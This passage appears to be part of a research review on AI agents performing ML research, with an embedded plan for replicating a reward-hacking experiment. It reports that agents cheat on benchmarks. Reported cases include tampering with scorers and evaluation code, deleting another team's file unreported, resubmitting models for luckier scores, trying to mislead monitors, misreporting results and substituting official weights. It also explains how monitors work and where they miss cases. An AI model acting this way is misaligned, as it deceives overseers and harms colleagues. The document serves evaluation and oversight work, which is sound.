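Newer models still cheat. Lim and colleagues examined six preliminary runs of Claude Fable 5 and found contamination and changes to the official evaluation interface in some of the records. In one AIME run, the agent reported 13.3% from its own evaluation, but the official evaluation gave zero. They don't say that the agent cheated in that run, but using a different evaluation procedure was enough to invalidate the reported gain.

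### Cheating rates in December 2026

The security company Gray Swan publishes cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

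These scenarios only partly resemble model training. In the example Faisal describes, the agent had to free up space in a shared build cache. It deleted a 9,100MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. An agent short of disk space during a training run could easily do the same with someone else's checkpoints. Gray Swan also counts tampering with a scorer, which is close to what happened in the early PostTrainBench tests. But clearing a cache is a much smaller job than working through ten hours of failed training runs, and the API violation came only after such a series of failures.

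The rates are still useful for choosing between models. If they carried over to training work and runs were independent, the chance of at least one case of cheating in 20 runs would be 15% at a rate of 0.8% and 57% at a rate of 4.1%, so even an agent with a low rate needs checking. A model's maker is a poor guide to how often it cheats. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had no flags on PostTrainBench, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash came last in Gray Swan's test.

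### When the base model has already seen the test

An agent can follow every rule and still report an inflated gain if the base model was trained on test questions. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* compares models that saw leaked test questions during pretraining with models that didn't. The leak raised scores at first, but the advantage could shrink to almost nothing after 25 billion more tokens of training.

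Post-training on clean data then brought the advantage back. SFT inflated scores only on the leaked tests (GSM8K and a set of programming problems), while RL also raised scores on similar tests that hadn't leaked. A check on the base model can therefore miss contamination, and an improvement on a second, similar test doesn't rule it out. Testing on questions written after the base model's release is the safest way to avoid it.

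### How much a score can vary by chance

A test has a limited number of questions, so a model's score depends partly on which questions it happens to include. If a model answers a share p of such questions correctly and the test has n of them, the typical size of this error is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a model that scores 10% on the 30 AIME problems, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 30) = 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points. That score means the model solved three problems, which is consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 26%. For a model that scores 65% on the 1,319 GSM8K problems, the standard error is only 1.3 points.

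In a comparison between two models, both scores have random error. The last column below shows the gap that chance alone would reach only about one time in 20.

| Test | Problems | Score | Standard error | Gap needed between two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 10% | 5.5 points | 15 points |
| GSM8K, small sample | 50 | 65% | 6.7 points | 19 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | 50% | 3.9 points | 11 points |
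| GSM8K, full test | 1,319 | 65% | 1.3 points | 3.6 points |

On AIME, a 15-point gap means four or five more problems solved, which is more than the whole gain in most of the AIME results so far. Lim and colleagues allow eight tries per AIME problem, which makes small successes more likely to show up but harder to interpret. If all the problems were equally hard, a model that answered correctly only 0.9% of the time would solve about two of the 30 in eight tries each.

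If both models answer the same questions, a paired comparison is more sensitive. Suppose the two models in the partial-credit experiment disagree on 150 GSM8K problems, with the partial-credit model right on 90 and the other model right on 60. The difference is 30 problems, or 2.3 points, which is less than the 3.6 in the table. But if the models were equally good, those 150 problems would split roughly evenly, and the difference would have a typical error of √150, or about 12. A difference of 30 is about two and a half times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This calculation needs both models' results on each question, so the agent should save them.

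### Small samples and the best checkpoint

Running a full test takes time, and PostTrainBench's instructions suggest using fewer questions during development, but the smaller tests can be misleading. In two runs from Lim and colleagues' logs, agents tested the untrained Qwen3-1.7B on 50 GSM8K problems and got 20% and 16%. On all 1,319 problems, the same model scored 10.8% and 12.4% in two measurements. Both small samples gave scores that were too high, perhaps because they used the same first 50 problems in the file.

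An inflated score for the base model makes the gain from training look smaller than it is. In the run where the base model scored 20%, the final model scored 49.3% on 150 problems, an apparent gain of 29 points. Compared with the base model's full-test score of 10.8%, the gain is about 38 points.

An inflated score for the trained model creates a false gain, and agents make this more likely by testing many checkpoints and keeping the best score. Suppose an agent saves ten checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and tests each on a different set of 50 problems. Each score has a standard error of 6.9 percentage points. The best of the ten scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors too high, so the agent would report about 71%. With 1,319 problems per checkpoint, it would report about 62%.

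Agents normally test all their checkpoints on the same questions. Choosing the best checkpoint then inflates the score less than if each were tested on different questions, because an unusually easy question helps every checkpoint. But if the set as a whole is unusually easy, every checkpoint looks better than it is. In HumanEval runs with GPT-5.2 as the driver, Lim and colleagues found that tests on 20 to 50 problems overstated the model's score on the full set.

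In one GLM-5.2 run, the best GSM8K score on 200 problems was 68.0%, and the submitted model scored 65.4% on 700 problems. Selecting the highest score would produce a drop of this size, but the drop is also small enough to be chance.

### The same run twice

Even a perfect test measures only one trained model, and another run with the same instructions may produce a very different one. In the study by Lim and colleagues, the scores from Opus 4.6's three unaided GSM8K runs had a standard deviation of 9.6 points, about seven times the standard error of the test. Fable 5's two GSM8K runs on the same base model ended at 34.9% and 2.0%, even though the training loss improved throughout the second run.

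Because of this spread, the paper's evidence that the three aids helped Opus 4.6 on GSM8K is suggestive at best. The gain was 12.6 points, with a standard error of about six points, based on three runs with the aids and three without. On HumanEval, the gain was 31 points with a standard error of about seven, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

Most of that variation probably came from the agent making different decisions each time. If a person fixes the code and settings, as a comparison of two rewards requires, only the random seed changes between runs. The seed controls details such as the order of the training problems and which answers the model samples. The spread should then be smaller, but finding out how much smaller requires repeating the run.

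### Checks before believing a gain

The most useful precaution is a final test that the agent can't access. PostTrainBench doesn't have one. In an RL experiment, the agent can choose checkpoints with a development set while the final questions stay on another machine. This isn't enough if the questions are also on the internet. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, found that most of the cheating in its coding tests relied on the public web and repository history. It now removes the history before the agent starts and routes network traffic through a proxy. For a small mathematics experiment, writing a few hundred new problems may be easier.

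Someone other than the agent should then load the submitted model and evaluate it with a clean copy of the test software. This catches altered evaluation code and honest mistakes, such as the AIME run whose score went from 13.3% to zero. The evaluator can also compare the weights with the developer's official model, which would reveal Kimi K2.5's substitution in seconds as an exact match.

An audit of the training data and code must check for violations that a new test might not reveal, such as forbidden API use. A language model can do much of this work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on and found that a language model judge was highly effective at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases. Using hidden tests alongside the judge caught little more cheating. Post-training cases are less clear-cut, because the judge has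 to decide whether thousands of training examples overlap with a test, possibly indirectly through another dataset.

Judges also miss cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used one to look for cheating in security tests, checked it against examples people had found by hand, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating its tool found but warns that the tool may have missed others. A further weakness of PostTrainBench's original judge was that its instructions listed unclear cases as violations but also told it to clear a run if the arguments against contamination were stronger.

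False alarms make up a larger share of flags when an agent rarely breaks the rules. Suppose a judge catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of clean runs. About 87% of its flags are correct for an agent that breaks the rules in 14% of its runs, but only about 24% are correct for an agent that does so in 0.8%. A person should therefore read the evidence behind each flag before discarding a run.

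An agent's code and logs are better evidence of cheating than its answers to questions, as Kimi K2.5's note in its script shows. All five models in the British tests cheated. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, when asked afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Each version of the experiment also needs several seeds, because none of these checks deals with luck in training. Suppose the partial-credit experiment uses three seeds per reward, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of two points. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.6 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the true spread, so the difference has to be about 4.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With ten seeds per reward and the same spread, a difference of about two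 points would be enough.

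## Results on research work outside the benchmarks

All of these checks require someone to have already decided what to measure. A benchmark's designers decide this for the agent, but researchers usually have to decide it themselves and then interpret the result. Several studies from 2026 show how agents perform when they have to do this part of the research and when they don't.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

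Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. Researchers who had written the papers then graded the agents' results as if reviewing for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

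One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data that no longer resemble the data it was built for. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 in credit for running Claude Opus 4.8, more credit for GPUs, and access to the open web. Opus 4.8 seemed well qualified because it had done well on both PaperBench's Code-Dev variant and PostTrainBench.

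The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, an agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. Kirgis and colleagues had asked collaborators for predictions beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The researchers did step in three times, to patch a bug in the scaffold, to add the sixth day and to ask for a more readable draft.

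On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the data-shift paper a 1, both clear rejections.

In the data-shift run, the agent tried and abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that nothing inside the model could provide the signal it had been looking for. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. In the persona run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Much later, it compared this method with an alternative that had the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. The comparison was a proper control and the agent reported it honestly, but the agent had already built the paper around the claim.

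The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human graders. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started over with a different approach. It's unclear how well these reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good.

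Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the data-shift question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, which made the opposite mistake. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had little left to test its chosen idea at a large enough scale.

The agents did not hide failed experiments or invent results in their papers. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case.

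Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. If each paper had a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, which was the collaborators' median prediction, both would still be rejected 49% of the time. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The way the agents failed is better evidence than the rejections themselves, because the same habits appeared with two different models and scaffolds. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

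### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI has far more data, because its researchers give work to agents every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, looks at how this is changing the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main estimates:

| Time a person would need | Completed without human help, March | Completed without human help, October |
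|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success also depended heavily on the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

An RL experiment needs both skills, and these figures suggest that it is safer to have an agent monitor the run than to have it build the inference engine. But a small experiment can use an existing engine, which is presumably much easier than writing serving code for OpenAI's own models.

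An earlier OpenAI report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), describes how OpenAI estimated success. An AI classifier judged from the agents' sessions whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Leaving these out can skew the success rate a lot. For example, if 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

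The September report also counted tasks as successes when a person had helped. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. The November figures include only work done without help, so they are a better guide to whether an agent can be left alone overnight.

OpenAI updated its method for November and warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which could raise the success rate even if the agents did not improve. If agents complete 60% of routine tasks and 20% of unusual ones, for example, increasing the routine share from 10% to 65% would raise the overall success rate from 24% to 46%. Explaining the whole increase would take a shift that large, so better agents probably account for at least part of it.

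According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's Codex helped produce key insights about pretraining for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, so the weakness may be shrinking.

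### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tests agents on jobs its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing charts. Graders hold agents to the same standard as employees, using a rubric that an agent must meet in full before Epoch would hand over the job.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first in October 2026, with an average score of 65%. They stress that 65% is still a failure, because a person has to find and repair the rest. The points may also come mostly from the easier parts of the rubric. For example, agents were good at proposing research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

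In one of their examples, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot study of several language models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. The agent then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The same mistake could easily happen in an RL experiment, where an agent comparing two rewards might conclude that one of them doesn't work.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on this work.

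In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings, much like the agents in the shadow evaluations. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let an agent grade its own experiment.

No model passed any task, but this result understates what agents can do, partly because Epoch removes tasks that agents have mastered. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task in October because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch has now partly automated chart-making. Two Claude models also matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

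### A fixed metric and an open method

Two benchmarks from February 2026 fall between these studies and a test like PostTrainBench. Both give the agent a metric to improve, but the metric comes from recent research and the agent has to find a new method.

*ResearchGym* (2026) uses five papers that conferences selected for special presentation. The agent gets each paper's data, grading code and older methods for comparison, but not the paper's own new method. A GPT-5 agent improved on the older methods in only 1 of 15 runs. Yet one run did better than the published paper's method, so the agent can produce such results, but far from reliably. *AIRS-Bench* (2026) has 20 tasks from recent papers and supplies no starting code. Agents beat the best published result on four tasks and fell short on the other 16.

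Agents therefore need more than a fixed metric to succeed. Published methods in these areas already perform well, which leaves little room for improvement, whereas standard techniques can greatly improve an untrained base model.

### Ten failures with a score

Agents did much better in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and complying with disguised harmful requests. The target models had 2 to 7 billion parameters and, unlike PostTrainBench's base models, could already follow instructions.

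For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, starting from a literature survey prepared by other agents. Each agent proposed a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU, and received a score. It then posted the result on a board that the other agents could read.

The score combined three to five public benchmarks. For each, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the training had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these values, which is the nth root of the product of n values. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. If any benchmark doesn't improve at all, the whole score is zero.

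The agents mostly used well-known methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on better answers it had written itself. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. Half an hour leaves little time to generate rollouts, so the study is better evidence about these methods than about RL. On two failures, the agents switched from SFT to preference optimisation after the latter scored better, unlike the agents that stayed with one strategy on PostTrainBench. Each attempt began in a fresh session and could build on other agents' results, which may have made switching easier.

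For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

This may have reduced the models' general ability. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly did so, but their tests were small, so a drop usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 points for them to reject a method. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell for all ten chosen methods, by around ten points for half of them. Each drop could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten.

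### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat them on all seven. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the methods from six researchers.

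The contest was uneven because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure. Trying so many methods also somewhat inflates the agents' best score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison. The result shows what an agent can do with many quick attempts at about $4 an hour, but it is little evidence of who has better ideas.

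In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and another 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents in both groups could revise their methods, and the two groups ended with similar scores. Here, a good first idea seems to have mattered less than the chance to test and improve it.

### How the study controlled cheating

Before any training, a monitor driven by Opus 4.8 read the agent's code and blocked methods that used test questions or data from the agent or any larger model. The agent also had to write a short description of its method before seeing any results, and a second monitor checked the description against the code. A separate program scored the trained model and rejected any code that had changed since approval. The operating system blocked the agents from accessing the hidden benchmark.

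Afterwards, another monitor read the record of every attempt, and Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent had submitted the same model again in the hope of a luckier score. One of these reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a method that the study reported. In ten cases, the agent had made training data that copied a test's format, and in eight it had tried to mislead the monitor. (Some did more than one of these things.)

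An agent can resubmit an unchanged model without breaking any obvious rule about data or having access to the test. This is a deliberate version of picking the luckiest checkpoint, so anyone who lets an agent request scores should limit the number of requests or average the scores.

The 2.4% could be too low because the monitors and the agents used the same model and might share its blind spots. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

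### Why a fixed measure helps

With a fixed score and half-hour training runs, an agent can make up for weak judgement by trying many things and keeping what scores well, without knowing why it worked. This approach doesn't work when an experiment could fail because the idea is wrong, the test was too small or the code has a bug. The agents in the shadow evaluations tended to assume that the idea was wrong, and GPT-6 Astra treated a bad setting as a discovery.

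In the Anthropic study, people had already done much of the difficult thinking. Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model answers for every candidate benchmark. They excluded benchmarks on which the target model scored almost zero, since it might lack the ability, or was already nearly perfect. They also chose target models with plenty of room to improve. When they let the agents optimise a single benchmark instead of several, the results did not carry over to other tests, so the agents' success depended on people choosing the right measures.

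An earlier Anthropic study had a similar result. The task was to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. A score of 1 would mean that the strong model did as well as it would with correct labels. Anthropic reports that two researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods, while nine agents reached 0.97 within five days for about $18,000. The agents also found ways to cheat that the researchers hadn't expected.

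Agents can also improve a model's score on measures that don't have right and wrong answers. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which was scored by an automated audit in which one AI model invents difficult situations and grades how another behaves. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, but in about 60 hours it raised the early version's score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%.

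OpenAI's figures fit this pattern less well. Agents completed only a quarter of the tasks involving code that serves a model, although it is fairly easy to test whether such code produces the right output quickly enough. They succeeded most of the time at monitoring training runs, which takes some interpretation. Difficulty and familiarity clearly matter too. Most faults in a training run have probably happened before, while serving code for a new model may have no close precedent.

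The partial-credit experiment is closer to the Anthropic study than to the shadow evaluations if a person chooses the test, gives both rewards the same training budget and says in advance how large a difference would count. The agent would still have to interpret surprises, such as a reward that stays flat, and would need permission to report that the experiment was inconclusive. Kirgis and colleagues required a finished paper and gave agents no way to decline, which may be one reason the data-shift agent turned six failed attempts into a general claim.

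## Worked example: giving an agent a small reward-hacking experiment

The partial-credit experiment is invented, so it has no published result to check an agent's work against. A safer first assignment is a small RL study that someone has already replicated. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) gave an open model a deliberately flawed reward, which it learned to exploit. The runs are short, the code is public and the effect is far too large to be due to chance. But the study is awkward to delegate, because the agent has to train a model to exploit its reward without doing the same on its own task.

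### What the study found

The target model, Qwen3-4B, writes Python solutions to medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles. Each prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. The flaw is that an answer can define its own run_tests(), which replaces the real tests. A wrong solution earns full reward if it is followed by a run_tests() that does nothing. The prompt doesn't mention that the function can be replaced.

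Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack the reward in 0.09% of its answers. Each run lasted 200 steps of GRPO with LoRA, and in every run with the flaw, the model discovered it after about 80 to 100 steps. The trained models then hacked in about 79% of their answers to test problems. In another 14%, they solved the problem but also replaced the tests. Models trained without the flaw hacked in about 0% of answers. A run took about three hours on four H200 GPUs, or about 12 GPU-hours.

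The original study used three seeds. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used ten, and the model hacked in all ten runs on the standard problems. A user also commented on the project's page on Manifund, a funding site, that the code replicates (*Mitigating reward hacking through RL training interventions*). So if an agent doesn't get the result, the most likely reason is a mistake in its set-up, though there are other possible reasons. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes other coding problems on which Qwen models were very slow to learn to hack unless the prompt asked them to.

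### How a rare trick takes over

In the follow-up, a solution earns 3 points for passing all the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. The model writes 256 solutions per step, 16 for each of 16 problems. At a rate of 0.09%, an attempt to replace the tests occurs about once every four steps.

Suppose the model can't solve a problem, and one of its 16 answers replaces the tests. That answer earns 3.5 points and the other 15 earn 0.5 each. GRPO's formula gives the hack an advantage of +3.87 and the others −0.26, so training strongly reinforces the hack. If eight of the other answers had been honest solutions, the hack would have received only +0.88, the same as each honest solution.

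Hacking should therefore spread fastest on hard problems, and Wong and colleagues found that it did. All runs hacked on problems that the model initially solved 20% of the time, but only 60% did on an easier set that it initially solved 49% of the time. An agent that cleans the data by removing problems the model can't solve could also remove the effect.

### Three conditions and a rule

The published comparison changes two things at once. The runs without the flaw also had a prompt that didn't mention the test function. A replication can separate the two changes with five runs in each of three conditions:

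- Flawed reward: the prompt names run_tests(), and an answer can replace it.
- Corrected reward: the prompt is the same, but the real tests run where an answer can't reach them.
- Published baseline: the tests are safe, and the prompt doesn't mention the function.

*Steering RL Training* counts a run as hacked once hacks outnumber correct answers in a training step. A reasonable rule for success is that at least four of the five flawed runs hack and none of the five corrected runs do. If the flaw made no difference and four of the ten runs happened to hack, the chance that all four were flawed runs would be only 2.4%. With three hacked runs, the chance would be 8%, which is too high for the result to be convincing.

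### Before training

The agent should start from a one-page plan that lists the conditions, everything they share and the rule for success. There is little evidence that agents plan experiments well, since none of the five benchmarks grades planning and one agent in the shadow evaluations ran its key control far too late. A person should write the plan or at least approve it, because a bad plan won't make the runs fail. A mistake such as giving one condition more training steps can go unnoticed for weeks.

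The agent has to set up a machine on which the public code completes a few training steps and a short test. It has a good chance of succeeding, because agents often fix crashes and missing files, and the inference engine already exists. The *RECLAIM* replication tests are less encouraging, though they used cheaper models.

Too few CPU cores can distort the results, because the environment executes every answer. Tests might time out, and correct solutions would then count as failures. *Steering RL Training* recommends at least 32 physical cores. A person can check for this problem by running LeetCode's reference solutions through the tests. They should all pass, because Wong and colleagues removed the problems where they didn't. The machine also needs to be isolated from other work, since training will reward code that tampers with its surroundings.

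The data and the reward carry the most risk. The agent must prepare 992 training problems, 238 test problems and two graders, one sound and one with exactly one flaw. When Lim and colleagues told an agent to switch to RL, it wrote a usable reward on all three tests, but no benchmark has measured how well agents build a reward that is wrong in one chosen way. Four handwritten answers test both graders in a minute:

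| Handwritten answer | Flawed grader | Corrected grader |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong solution | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong solution plus an empty run_tests() | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct solution plus an empty run_tests() | 3.5 | 3.5 |

A person should also compare the prompts with the originals word for word. In a single trial, a prompt that explained how run_tests() checks solutions lowered the hacking rate to about 21%, and an agent could easily add such an explanation to make the prompt clearer. Finally, the untrained model should solve about 20% of the training problems. A much higher rate means the agent has chosen easier problems.

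### During training

The agent must then produce 15 finished runs with saved checkpoints. This is probably its strongest stage, because the pipeline is ready-made, whereas in the forked runs an agent trained models with a GRPO pipeline it had built itself. The agent should train one seed of every condition before starting the next seed, so an early stop still leaves a fair comparison. A person can compare the logged GPU-hours with the rental bill. Typical failures are a run that ended at step 150 or one that restarted with different settings.

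During the runs, the agent has to log how many answers at each step are honest solutions, hacks, honest solutions that replaced the tests, and plain failures. The reward can't show this breakdown, because a hack earns as much as an honest solution.

OpenAI's agents were good at monitoring training runs for problems, but in this experiment the most obvious problem, reward hacking, is what the run is meant to produce. An agent may notice the hacking and repair the grader halfway through a run. The curves would then show hacking that rises and suddenly disappears. The instructions should say that the grader's flaw is deliberate. A person should also record a checksum of the grader (a short code that changes if the file does) before the first run and compare it after the last.

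### After training

Each trained model needs two tests, one with the flaw to measure hacking and one without it to measure programming skill. For the hacking test, *Steering RL Training* replaced the name run_tests in the prompt with similar names, to check that the model hadn't just memorised it. The easiest mistake is to define hacking too loosely. If the agent also counts honest solutions that replaced the tests, the hacking rate rises from 79% to 93%. Agents have altered evaluation code in other experiments, so a person should retest one model from each condition.

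Choosing the next step matters mainly if the flawed runs don't hack. Agents are weak at this and would probably keep adjusting the learning rate. A person can give them an order of checks in advance:

1. Does the handwritten hack still earn 3.5 points?
2. Does the prompt match the original?
3. Does the untrained model solve about 20% of the problems?
4. Did the run reach 200 steps?

If the answers are all yes, the agent should report that it found no hacking. It must not tell the target model about the flaw to prompt hacking, because the experiment tests whether the model discovers the flaw through RL without help.

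The agent's last output is the report, which needs checking because the agents in *RECLAIM* claimed far more successes than the judge confirmed. A typical failure would be reporting an average over five seeds without mentioning a sixth that the agent discarded.

### A real hack, a bug or a cheating agent

If the agent reports a hacking rate of 79%, there are three possible explanations. The target model may have learned to exploit the flaw. The grader or the counting script may have a bug, such as treating a crashed test as a pass. Or the agent may have raised the number, for example by first fine-tuning the model on examples of hacking. The agent can find the published figure online, so it could aim for that number.

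The first two controls are the corrected reward and the untrained model. The third is a measure of hacking that doesn't depend on the agent's code. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses held-out tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by hacking or by writing special cases for the tests.

The same idea works well here. A person takes 100 test problems and puts a wrong expected output into the hidden tests of each, so an honest solution fails. The model can't see the hidden tests and so can't write special cases for them. Only an answer that replaces the tests can pass. Models trained with the flawed reward should pass about 93% of the time, because answers that replace the tests pass even when they also contain an honest solution. The agent should never have access to these problems.

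| Check | The model learned to hack | The grader or the count has a bug | The agent inflated the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking by the untrained model | about 0.1% | often much higher | higher if the agent changed the prompt |
| Hacking after training with the corrected reward | near 0% | often as high as with the flawed reward | usually near 0% |
| First steps of the flawed runs | near 0%, with a rise later | often high from the start | high if the agent taught the trick beforehand |
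| Problems with wrong hidden tests | only models from the flawed reward pass | the untrained model may pass too | the pass rate may not fit the reported rate |

None of these checks shows whether an agent left out seeds that produced no reward hacking. A person can find missing runs by comparing the report with the rental bill, which covers every run. They can also repeat one flawed run from a clean copy of the public code.

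### What it costs

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of an H200 at $6.88 an hour on 28 November. At 12 GPU-hours per run, the budget looks like this:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main runs | 15 runs, 180 GPU-hours | $1,238 |
| Pilots, failed runs and testing | half as much again, 90 GPU-hours | $619 |
| Agent fees | a guess between two published cases | $500 |
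| Total | | about $2,360 |

The runs would take 45 hours one after another on a four-GPU machine. Twelve GPU-hours should be enough for each run, even a longer one, since Wong and colleagues needed 8 to 12 for 400 steps.

The agent's fees are the least certain item. On PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $25 for each ten-hour task, but the Claude Code agent that tuned RL runs for Fang and colleagues cost nearly $900 per task. A person's time is an additional expense, and two days of checking could easily cost as much as the main runs.

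GPU prices are unstable as well. The H200's price had risen 14.7% in a week, while The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a market with too much supply. In 2025 the original researchers paid about $60 for a 17.5 GPU-hour run, or $3.43 an hour. At that price, the whole experiment would cost about $1,430. The older H100 rents for $2.95 an hour, so it would be cheaper unless the runs took more than 2.3 times as long as on the H200. A model of this size with LoRA should fit in the H100's smaller memory.

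The allowance for failed runs may be too low for a new experiment. Manifund lists $7,025 of GPU rental for the original study, enough for at least 117 runs at $60. The study seems to describe only about half that many, so much of the money probably went to development. An agent that starts from the finished code avoids most of that development cost.

### Eight stages at 95%

Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of getting each of the eight stages right. If the stages are independent, the chance that all eight are right is 0.95 multiplied by itself eight times, or 66%. At 90% per stage it is 43%, and at 99% it is 92%. (These rates are only illustrations, because nobody has measured success at every stage of such an experiment.)

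The 66% is misleading because it doesn't account for the agent repairing its mistakes. Mistakes in set-up, training and monitoring usually show up as a crash, a timeout or a strange curve, and agents can repair many of them. If the agent repairs 90% of its mistakes at these three stages, the success rate of each stage rises to 99.5%, and the chance that the whole experiment is right rises from 66% to 76%.

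Mistakes at the other five stages, such as a weak plan or a loose definition of hacking, usually raise no error message. If the agent has a 95% chance of getting each of these stages right, 23% of the experiments that reach a finished report contain at least one hidden mistake. Better repair skills let more experiments reach a report but don't change that share. A person who catches 80% of the hidden mistakes lowers it to 5%, so checking those five stages is a better use of time than watching for crashes.

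The stages aren't independent either. An agent that misunderstands the flaw will probably build the grader, the counting script and the report on the same misunderstanding. Mistakes are therefore concentrated in fewer experiments, so the chance of a fully correct experiment is higher than the product of the stages' success rates. But the bad experiments are harder to spot, because their parts are consistent with one another.

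### The decision worth most

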